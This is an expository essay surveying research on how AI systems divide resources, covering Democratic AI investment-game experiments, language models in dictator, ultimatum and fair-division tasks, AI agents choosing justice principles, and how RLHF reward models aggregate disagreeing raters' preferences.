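In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), participants in Britain and the United States played an investment game in groups of four rather than choosing a principle. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Players decided how many coins to keep and how many to invest in a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" then divided it among the players.

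The researchers began with three ways of dividing the fund. The first gives everyone an equal share. The second gives players 1.6 times what they invested. The third pays players according to the fraction of their coins they invested, so one who invests 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as one who invests 10 out of 10. If the richest player invests 5 of 10 coins and the other three each invest both of their 2 coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

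| Way of dividing the fund | Richest player receives | Each other player receives | Richest player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Proportional return | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Return relative to endowment | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Equal division gives everyone a reason to keep their coins and share in the returns on other people's investments. Proportional return removes that incentive but preserves the initial inequality. Return relative to endowment helps the poorer players but gives the richest little reason to invest. In this example, the richest player would end up with 10 coins by investing nothing and only 6.4 by investing everything. Under this rule, the richest player's investments did not rise over the ten rounds when the other players had only 2 or 4 coins.

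Koster and colleagues then trained an AI system to find a more popular rule. They first built simulated players, neural networks that imitated how earlier participants had invested. The more a simulated player received under a rule, relative to its endowment, the more likely it was to vote for that rule. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the AI system to win as many of these votes as possible against a rival rule, return relative to endowment, which was the strongest of the simple rules in simulations. They tested the learned rule on new people, used the results to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process to reach the final version.

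In the tests, people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again.

| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 776 | 66.2% |
| Proportional return | 740 | 60.8% |
| Return relative to endowment | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
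| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The learned rule resembles return relative to endowment, but it pays almost nothing to players who invest less than about half of their coins, which gives the richest player a reason to invest. Its advantage over return relative to endowment disappeared in the most unequal groups, where the learned rule received 47.4% of the votes.

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The researchers compared them with the learned rule only in groups with endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4). The referees responded less than the rule did to how much people invested, and gave the poorer players too little when those players had invested most of what they had.

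The rule trained on selfish simulated players failed for a different reason. In unequal groups, it paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped investing. This hurt everyone, including the poorer majority the rule was meant to win over.

### Why votes need not protect the worst off

The learned rule helped people who started with less, but the votes it was based on were not judgements about fairness. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the preprint of the study, reports that players' own payouts relative to their endowments best predicted their votes. Statistical models that included inequality or other players' payouts fitted the votes less well.

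The learned rule may therefore favor poorer players because their votes take fewer coins to win and because they outnumber the richer player three to one. One more coin raises a player's relative payout by 0.5 if their endowment is 2, but by only 0.1 if it is 10.

Voting could have the opposite effect if the worst off were a minority. Suppose one rule leaves four people with (1, 8, 8, 8) and another leaves them with (6, 7, 7, 7). If everyone votes for the rule that gives them the higher payoff, the first wins by three votes to one. Yet if payoffs measure well-being, the second is better on the total-welfare, priority and equality views, and under maximin. Compared with the second rule, the first gives the poorest person five units less and each of the others only one unit more, but votes count equally regardless of how much each voter gains or loses.

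Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protection for minorities to the goal the AI system learns to pursue. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) also discuss better voting rules, more careful selection of voters, and deliberation among voters.

Another problem is the learned rule's penalty for low investment. Every player could afford to invest everything because the coins were only a bonus, but outside the game, some people contribute little because they need what they have to live on. A rule based only on the fraction contributed would treat them as free-riders.

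### Principles compared with votes

Both experiments produced rules that help the disadvantaged, but for different reasons. Behind the veil of ignorance, most participants chose to help the worse off without knowing their own position. In the investment game, participants knew their endowments and mostly voted for what paid them best.

People can discuss a stated principle and object to it, but it leaves much undecided, including how large a loss in the total is acceptable for a small gain to the worst off. A rule learned from votes specifies a division for every situation in the game. However, its content depends on who votes and how unequal they are to begin with, so a developer could not safely apply it to a different group. An experiment could combine the two methods by having people try several rules and then vote before they learn their endowment for the final round. This would show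 whether they still favor a rule that penalizes low investment when they don't know whether they will be rich or poor.

### Later versions of the investment game

In the original study, the researchers chose the rival rule that the AI system trained against. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for this choice. People played two games under the same rule and voted for the one they preferred, so the games differed only in how people had behaved. The AI system learned from these votes, and the researchers repeated the process with the improved rule. After seven rounds with 1,656 people, new participants preferred the resulting rule to a rival that earlier work had shown to be strong, although the AI system had never trained against it.

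Other versions replaced votes with a goal that the researchers chose. In *The Good Shepherd* (2022), an AI system learned to maximize the players' total payoff in a similar game, and it did better than rules from the economics literature with human players. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, also aimed for the largest total, but in a game with a shared pool that could run out. The AI system gave players money from the pool, and they decided how much to return. It learned to withhold money briefly from players who returned nothing, and to divide the money more equally when the pool was full. In the first test, players earned about 150% more than under the best simple rule, which gave each player money in proportion to what that player had last returned. They also ended up more equal, although the AI system had not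 been trained to reduce inequality.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behavior. It divides a share w of the money equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where

w = (units in the pool / 200)^22.

The rule divides all the money equally when the pool holds its maximum of 200 units, but only about 10% of it equally when the pool holds 180. A newly trained version of the AI system produced a larger total than this simple rule, but also more inequality. Players preferred the rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand.

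Players may have preferred the simple rule because they understood it, so their preference doesn't necessarily show that people will accept a smaller total for more equality. They had read an explanation of how the rule worked, but they learned only that the AI system aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

### When a language model divides money for one person

In all these experiments, the AI system served a whole group, but an AI assistant may act for one person who has something to gain. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked participants to rate what is appropriate when a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, makes a decision on someone's behalf. Participants received a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the ratings measure what people believe others find acceptable.

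In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Some read that a person had made the division, and others that the person had left it to a language model. Both groups rated an even split highest. For every gift from nothing to £7, the group that read about the model gave lower ratings than the group that read about a person. For larger gifts, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

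Niszczota and Antoniou emphasize that people are less tolerant of ungenerous divisions when a model makes them. But the rating for an even split also fell by 0.20, about as much as the rating for giving £4 (0.21). An even split is not ungenerous, so part of the objection seems to be to delegating the decision at all.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject different offers in an ultimatum game. They found it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. They also found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person. But they found it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half the money when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think such a model is being unfair to the person it represents. People may also have taken the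 generous offer for a mistake.

Actual behavior does not always match these ratings. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a study by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI system than from a person, and rejected generous offers less often. People in that study played repeatedly, whereas Niszczota and Antoniou asked about a single decision. In an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues (2003), people objected less to low offers from a computer than from a person. People may now be more inclined to hold an AI system, or the person who uses it, responsible for an unfair offer.

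## How language models divide resources

Researchers have given language models many of the tasks used in earlier experiments with people. These models learn from human text and from people's judgements of their answers. They often favor the same principle as most people, but they disagree with one another less than people do, and small changes in wording can change their choices.

### Goods that people value differently

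Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to share several goods among a few people. They took ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007 and gave each one to each model 100 times. One problem has three goods and 5 units of money to divide among three people, here called Ann, Ben and Carol, who value the goods differently.

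| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Carol | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ann gets the first good, Ben the second and Carol the third, their shares are worth (45, 40, 45) to them. Giving Ben the money makes the values (45, 45, 45), which is both the equal and the maximin solution. This division was proposed by 55% of the human respondents and appeared in 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of the other two models'.

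Carol would still rather have Ann's good, which is worth 50 to her. Giving Carol the money instead leads to (45, 40, 50) and makes the division envy-free, meaning nobody prefers another person's share. About 13% of people proposed this division, and it appeared in about 4% of Gemini's answers. Giving Carol the first and third goods produces the largest total and leaves Ann with at most the 5 units of money.

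Across the ten problems, the models proposed envy-free or efficient divisions much more often than equal ones. In a problem where the equal division had no advantage other than being equal, 33% of people proposed it, but GPT-4o did so in only one of its 100 answers and the other models never did.

This gap is not evidence that the models were less fair. In every problem except the one above, the equal division was wasteful, because another division would have given somebody more and nobody less. Prioritarians and moderate egalitarians would also reject the equal division. Some people who proposed it may have been strong egalitarians, while others may not have noticed the better division.

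The models' answers may also reflect how they searched for a solution. In their explanations, they often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, and made mistakes when comparing values. This procedure tends to produce a large total or an envy-free division, but rarely an equal division.

When Hosseini and Khanna offered models four or five ready-made divisions, so that they didn't have to search for one, GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. GPT-4o and Claude had therefore probably proposed few equal divisions because they failed to find them.

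However, giving models a list of options does not always make them more egalitarian. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models chose the division with the largest total far more often from a list than when they produced a division themselves. Finding out how a system will divide resources therefore requires testing it in the format people will use.

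In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to play one of four pirates sharing ten items, and to say whether their own share was acceptable or they wanted to swap. In one question, the share was worth $73 to the pirate, out of a total of $236. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people given the same questions.

The models were much stricter than people about which shares they accepted. When everyone's share was visible, people accepted 86% of the shares that met one of three standards weaker than envy-freeness, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 19%. The models agreed to more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people agreed to fewer than half. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, which a substantial proportion of people did.

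### AI agents behind the veil

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents first ranked the four principles individually, then took turns speaking and voted by secret ballot. The researchers told them to act like college students and recorded their earnings as account balances. Unlike the original student participants, the agents took no comprehension test and could not propose their own principles.

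The main version and the versions in three languages used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. The Chinese models were DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni 30B, and the US models were gpt-oss-120B, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast.

| Groups | Floor constraint | Maximin | Highest average | Range constraint | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
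| AI, main version | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| AI, Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI, US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| AI, English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI, Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| AI, Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups converge on the floor constraint more strongly than human groups, because 29 of 33 AI groups chose it, compared with 23 of 34 student groups. But all seven student groups that failed to agree were in the Polish sessions, which the moderators cut short. Among groups that reached agreement, 29 of 30 AI groups and 23 of 27 student groups chose the floor, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18). The individual rankings are better evidence that AI groups are more uniform, because the agents' rankings moved closer to the group's choice than the students' did.

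The choice of model mattered more. Of the 33 groups that ran on Chinese models, 14 chose maximin, compared with four groups on US models and none in the main version. This doesn't show that Chinese training data leads models to choose maximin, because the two sets of models differ in other ways and one model could account for most of the maximin choices. Groups of agents are also less independent of one another than groups of students. A third of the main version's groups ran at a setting that removes random variation from the answers, so groups on the same model may have been nearly identical.

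Language mainly affected whether the agents agreed. Agents with Spanish personas began with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety. Of their 34 groups, 15 reached no agreement, and 17 of the 19 that did agree chose the floor constraint. AI and student groups that chose the same principle may still have wanted quite different minimums, as the student groups did from one another.

### Splitting money with one other person

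Language models usually give away half in the dictator game, while people give away about 28% on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, found even splits in most of the eight models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found near-even splits in most of their models, which included Gemma 3 27B, Phi 4 and Mistral Small 3.2. They fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the choices and concluded that the models were more averse to inequality than people usually are.

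An even split is weak evidence for that conclusion. The total is the same however the dictator divides it, so a model that gives equal weight to both people's money would rate every division the same and may pick half by convention. The model also loses nothing by giving money away, because it has no use for it. Its position is therefore closer to a spectator's than a stakeholder's, and human spectators also mostly divide a fixed sum equally.

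Estimates from the ultimatum game have also been compared with an unreliable human pattern. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, put Gemma-7B's α, its dislike of being behind, at 0.454 and its β, its dislike of being ahead, at 0.542. They argue that this reverses the human pattern, in which α is larger than β. But that pattern fails more often than it holds, and Gemma-7B's α is almost the same as Nunnari and Pozzi's average for people.

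The estimate of α also conflicts with the model's behavior. With an α of 0.454, a responder should refuse any offer below 24%, yet Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma-7B accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 implies an α of at most 0.125.

Their β comes from the model's average offer, which may reflect an attempt to avoid rejection as well as a dislike of being ahead. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that models' reasoning linked even their "altruistic" offers to the risk of rejection. But not every model adjusts its offers to this risk. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading models, and only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

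Personas and wording can change how much a model gives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 46% on average without a persona, 49% when told to be generous and 22% when told to be selfish. Cook and colleagues found that their models kept more when the division was described as a currency exchange, and that this wording had a larger effect than personas did.

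Even trivial changes to a prompt's wording can affect how much a model gives away. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the prompt called the money "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". Longer system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, made several models more generous. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 mostly split the money evenly, whatever the amount or currency.

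### Preferences and mistakes

A model may also make choices that don't match its preferences, because it plans badly, repeats its last move or picks partly at random. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October, estimate preferences and mistakes together. If the model receives x and its partner y, they take the value of the outcome to be

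M × [(1 − w)x + wy] − Q × |x − y| + V × (the effect on the environment).

The part in square brackets has the same form as Charness and Rabin's formula, with w as the weight on the partner's payoff. M, Q and V are the weights on money, the gap and the environment. A negative Q would mean the model favors inequality.

The probability that the model picks an option is proportional to e^(p × value), where p measures how reliably it picks the better option. At p = 0 it chooses at random. The full method also allows for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional random choices.

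Varying the payoffs helps separate preferences from mistakes. Suppose each token a model contributes to a public good returns 0.6 to each of two players, so the model loses 0.4 and its partner gains 0.6. If only the money counts, the model should contribute when w is above 0.4. A model that contributes half the time may have a w close to 0.4, or it may be choosing at random. If the partner's return rises to 1, contributing becomes worthwhile at any w above about 0.29. A model with a w close to 0.4 will then contribute more often, but one choosing at random will not.

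Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games with a scripted partner and in 15 one-off tasks of the kind economists use to measure people's preferences. In the one-off tasks, models without a persona gave their own and their partner's payoff about equal weight. In the games, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Preferences estimated from the one-off tasks also predicted lower payoffs than the models earned in the games, even in the last round, when planning ahead no longer mattered. A model that looks generous in one-off tasks may therefore favor its own payoff in a longer interaction.

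The weight on inequality, Q, was close to zero in both settings. With two players, the lower payoff equals half the total minus half the gap between the payoffs, so this also suggests little special concern for the worse-off player. Cook and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but they used different models and had them divide a fixed sum.

When Abels and colleagues gave the models personas, the estimates followed the broad priorities in the instructions but not the exact weights. Models told to care only about reducing inequality had an average Q of 0.98 in the games, where the maximum is 1. But the estimated weight on money was about 0.47 to 0.48 whether the persona was meant to give it a third or a half of the total weight. The researchers used a single wording for each persona, and they acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that there is only one way to separate preferences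 from mistakes.

### Lost variety and remembered answers

A model can match the average human choice without choosing as most people do. In the dictator game, people give away 28% of the money on average, but many give nothing and many give half. A model that always gave 28% would match the average even though very few people give that amount.

Han and colleagues therefore compared the models' answers with both the most common human answer and individual people's answers. Phi-4-14B matched the most common answer on 82% of the questions and individual answers 67% of the time. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the figures were 68% and 61%. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people mostly agreed with one another, and lower in the disputed cases where advice would be most useful. Training Phi-4-14B further on the human answers mainly taught it to repeat the most common one.

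Models may also repeat the results of a famous experiment from their training text. Cook and colleagues found that models' written reasoning sometimes referred to known games and results. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's findings have been in print since 1987, so the AI agents may have learned in training that groups choose a floor. They may equally have learned Rawls's conclusion that a veil of ignorance leads to maximin. Recall of training text could therefore explain either of the two most common choices in the AI groups.

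Disguising the task can test whether models' choices depend on recognizing the experiment, but the disguise can also change other things. Presenting the task as a currency exchange, for example, removes the suggestion that the other person deserves a share, so models might keep more of the money even if they had never read about the dictator game.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that a model does more than recall an answer when it gives money away. They identified patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that differed between generous and selfish prompts in the dictator game, then strengthened or reversed these patterns in other games. In a trust game, where a player decides how much to invest with a partner, strengthening the patterns raised the model's average investment from 16% of its money to 43%, and reversing them lowered it to 3%. The same intervention hardly changed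 its answers to three arithmetic puzzles. The patterns seem to affect social choices in general, at least in this small model. But the trust game is also famous, so the model may have seen answers to it in training. A better test would use new problems and collect the human answers only after the model's training had ended.

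## Learning distributive preferences from human feedback

How a language model divides money depends partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that uses people's judgments of its answers. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores each answer to predict what people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. When the answers concern who should get what, the scores depend on what raters think is fair and on how the training combines the choices of raters who disagree.

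### From comparisons to a single score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two options have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If one option leads by 1, the chance that the rater prefers it is 73%, and if it leads by 2.2, the chance is 90%. Developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged.

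The formula describes one person whose choices are partly random. When 70% of raters prefer A, the fitted scores are the same whether the population is divided or everyone is identical and picks A 70% of the time. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use the term "mythical user" for the imaginary person these scores describe.

Suppose raters with nothing at stake compare three distributions of well-being: X = (10, 10, 10), Y = (12, 14, 25) and Z = (5, 20, 50). Half hold the equality view with k = 1, 40% follow maximin and 10% care only about the total. These proportions are invented, but experiments also find several types of people and no consensus. The last column adds a fourth option, W = (9, 9, 9), which gives each person slightly less than X does.

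| Raters | Share | Ranking of three options | Ranking of four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 50% | X, Y, Z | X, W, Y, Z |
| Maximin | 40% | Y, X, Z | Y, X, W, Z |
| Total | 10% | Z, Y, X | Z, Y, X, W |

Among three options, X, Y and Z, half of the raters prefer X to Y and the other half prefer Y to X, while 90% prefer X to Z and 90% prefer Y to Z. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the formula fits these shares exactly by giving X and Y the same score and Z a score 2.2 lower. The mythical user is indifferent between X and Y, although no actual rater is. Y gives all three people more than X does, so only raters willing to level down prefer X.

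Suppose we now add W to the comparisons. Everyone prefers X to W, but only half of the raters prefer Y to W. X therefore wins more of its comparisons than Y does, and its score rises to about 0.67 above Y's. The fitted model now predicts that 66% of raters prefer X to Y, though no rater's view of X or Y has changed and the true share is still 50%.

The next stage of training can enlarge such a gap. The standard version multiplies the system's probability of giving each answer by e^(t × score), where t measures how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. A system that was equally likely to recommend X and Y becomes about twice as likely to recommend X as Y at t = 1, and about 29 times as likely at t = 5.

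### Why the extra option matters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled rewards follow a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. In the example, X and Y both have a count of 70% at first. Adding W raises X's count to 80% and lowers Y's to 63%.

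The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

Specialists in voting disagree about whether the Borda count is a good rule. Halpern and his co-authors say it favors broadly acceptable compromises over divisive options, but may let bland answers win. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, stress that near-copies of an option can change the winner, averaging can dilute what a majority wants, and rare but important preferences can disappear.

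The example shows both the first and the second failure. Y is the natural compromise because no one ranks it last, but it only ties with X. If one percent of the raters switch from equality to maximin, a 51% majority prefers Y to X and to W, and 90% prefer Y to Z. The pooled reward still ranks X first when W is among the options.

Language models often produce near-copies, since they can phrase one recommendation in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. Its guarantee requires raters to be almost evenly split between near-copies, but here everyone prefers 10 each to 9 each, so the guarantee does not apply. If X and W shared the weight of a single option, X's lead would shrink but not disappear.

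Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the maximin raters in the three-option case falsely report that they prefer Z to X, X's count falls from 70% to 50% and Y wins outright.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. In practice, one network scores all answers, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with this limitation can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Actual systems may therefore do better or worse than the Borda count suggests, and developers cannot tell which from the formula alone.

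### When raters have something to gain

Raters report a view about fairness when they judge a distribution between strangers, but may report only what suits them when they judge an assistant they use themselves. The method of pooling their ratings then determines how much each person's interests count, so choosing that method is a distributive choice, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one.

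Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, American federal aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This benefits the majority a little but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

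Suppose 80% of customers are rich and would each gain 1 unit of well-being if the chatbot dropped the information, while the other 20% would each lose 10. If customers choose by the Bradley–Terry formula according to their own well-being, 73% of the rich ones and almost none of the poor ones favor dropping it, which is 58% of all customers. The reward model therefore scores dropping it higher. But average well-being would fall by 1.2 units, and if the poorer students are also the worse off, the change is for the worse on the total-welfare, priority and equality views.

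The same 58% could come from a population in which everybody gains 0.34 units when the chatbot drops the information, and then dropping it would be right on the total-welfare view. We could not tell the two populations apart by collecting more data of the same kind, because the formula compresses large differences. A preference of 10 units affects the percentages only slightly more than a preference of 5.

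Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by a method's distortion, the ratio between the highest average well-being that any system could achieve and the average that the trained system achieves, in the worst case. They put everyone's well-being on a scale from 0 to 1 and let b stand for how reliably raters choose what is better for them. At b = 5, a rater picks the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time. If each rater makes one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least

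(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)),

which is about 2.5 at b = 5. For some populations, then, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average.

For large b, standard RLHF has at least about twice this minimum distortion, even with no limit on how far the system can move from its earlier behavior. Developers normally set such a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with b. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the minimum in both cases. It skips the scores and looks for a way of answering that raters would prefer to any other at least half the time. In the four-option example, it treats X and Y as tied, with or without W, and chooses Y if 51% of raters prefer Y.

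These results concern average well-being, so a method with low distortion may still neglect the worst off. For aims other than the total, one comparison per rater reveals even less. A population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same 50% split as one divided into two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. The intuition is that indifferent people often contradict themselves when asked twice, while members of opposed camps do not. But the developer has to keep each rater's answers together. RLHF and Nash learning both pool answers across raters, and Gölz and colleagues show that for these two methods the lower limit on distortion stays the same however many comparisons each rater makes.

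### Training for more than one kind of rater

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that developers should preserve disagreement when they fit the reward, because repairs after deployment come too late to address the cause. Developers can do this in several ways.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort raters into groups with similar preferences, fit a separate reward to each group, and train the system to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. In one test, the majority of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews and ignored length, while the maximin version served both groups better.

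This is maximin among groups of raters, not among the people who receive the resources. If each group in the three-option example gets 2 points for its first choice, 1 for its second and 0 for its last, X leaves the supporters of the total with 0, Z leaves the other two groups with 0, and Y leaves every group with at least 1. The method picks Y over X because X is the last choice of the 10% who care only about the total. It would still pick Y if Y were terrible for the poorest person, as long as each group ranked the options in the same order.

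Comparing rewards between groups also requires an assumption that can't be derived from the ratings. Adding 5 to all of one group's reward scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it may change which group has the lowest reward. Small groups also provide little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test and found that the method served the minority poorly when it made up less than about 20% of raters. They improved the results by using everyone's ratings to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own ratings to learn only how it differs.

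Another option is to give each group its own system. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated robots in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They found that when each user gave little feedback, a few group-specific versions served users better than one shared version or one version per user. This approach works for how a robot should walk, but not for a tax schedule or a kidney waiting list, where people who disagree have to live with the same decision.

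In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit a set of rewards without sorting raters into groups. For every pair of answers, the share of rewards that favor one answer should match the share of raters who prefer it. In the example, three rewards with weights of 50%, 40% and 10% would match exactly. So would a set in which 40% rank the options X, Y, Z, 50% rank them Y, X, Z, and 10% rank them Z, X, Y, although no rater holds that last ranking. A set of rewards can therefore reproduce how raters split on every pair without showing which rankings they hold.

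A developer can use such a set to show a user several answers, let the user choose a viewpoint, or draw one reward at random for each request. Showing several answers suits advice. Drawing a reward at random would be hard to defend in decisions about benefits, because two applicants in the same position could receive different amounts depending on which principle of justice came up.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) instead maximize total welfare while limiting how badly any person or group may fare. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case of this approach. They applied it to people's preferences about allocating kidneys and donated food, among other things. Here too, "welfare" means how well the system's decisions match a participant's preferences. The participant with the lowest welfare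 is therefore the one who disagrees most with the decisions, not necessarily a patient who goes without a kidney.

Other researchers use Atkinson's function itself. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to spend a limited budget for human ratings when an AI system guesses the rest. They give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for how accurately the training data represent that person's preferences, and maximize the weighted sum of

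(u + 0.5)^ρ / ρ.

This is Atkinson's function with γ = 1 − ρ. At ρ = 1, only average accuracy matters. At ρ = −5, the other main setting they tested, a small improvement for someone at 0.6 counts 2.7 times as much as one for someone at 0.8. With that setting and extra weight for a chosen group, human ratings for a fifth of the comparisons gave the system 75% to 86% of the gain it would have got from the true answers to all of them.

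### Counting inequality twice

An adjustable parameter makes the developer's priorities explicit, but using one can count the same concern twice. Suppose a developer estimates people's utilities from choices that already reflect inequity aversion, then applies a concave function to protect the worst off. Ann and Ben both have the average Fehr–Schmidt parameters, 0.467 for the dislike of being behind and 0.331 for the dislike of being ahead. The options are to pay Ann 4 and Ben 12, or to pay each of them 4.

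| What the developer adds up | (4, 12) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | **16** | 8 |
| Square roots of money | **5.46** | 4 |
| Utilities with inequity aversion | **9.62** | 8 |
| Square roots of those utilities | 3.57 | **4** |

Either adjustment by itself favors (4, 12). Together they favor taking 8 from Ben and giving Ann nothing.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the parameters measure. If the gap really makes Ann's life go worse, her well-being at (4, 12) is only 0.26, and a prioritarian has reason to care about that. But if Ann turns down unequal payoffs because she thinks them unfair, or wants to punish whoever proposed them, her refusal reflects a judgement about distribution rather than a loss of well-being. The developer would then count her judgement as harm to her and add another judgement about distribution. The ultimatum game, often used to estimate the first parameter,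 mixes all of these motives.

Ding and colleagues avoid the problem because their utilities measure only the accuracy of the data. A developer who wants to apply such a function to people's lives could estimate well-being from choices that affect only the chooser, and put all the concern for distribution into the function. Alternatively, the developer could keep the raters' own concern for distribution and add up the results without further adjustment.

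### What to ask raters, and whom

The experiments with people suggest that a plain question such as "Which answer is better?" will lead some raters to answer as spectators and others as stakeholders, whose own interests can dominate their answers, as they did in Bjerk's experiment. A developer should have raters decide for others if the goal is to learn their views about fairness, but should ask users about their own situation, and record it, if the goal is to learn what they need.

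Developers already mix instructions in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues examined a public data set in which some raters were told to prefer helpful answers and others harmless ones. They estimated a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range was wide where the two aims conflicted. The same technique could flag distributive questions on which raters disagree, though it would not show whether they disagree because of their principles, their interests or their instructions.

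Raters also need to know why one person has more. By the global study's estimates, about 63% of people reject an inequality that comes from a lottery, but only 27% reject one that comes from better performance. If a request leaves out the source, and half of the raters assume luck while half assume merit, about 45% would favor equalizing. The reward model would then learn to prefer responses that don't equalize, even in cases of pure luck, where most raters would have favored equalizing had they known the source.

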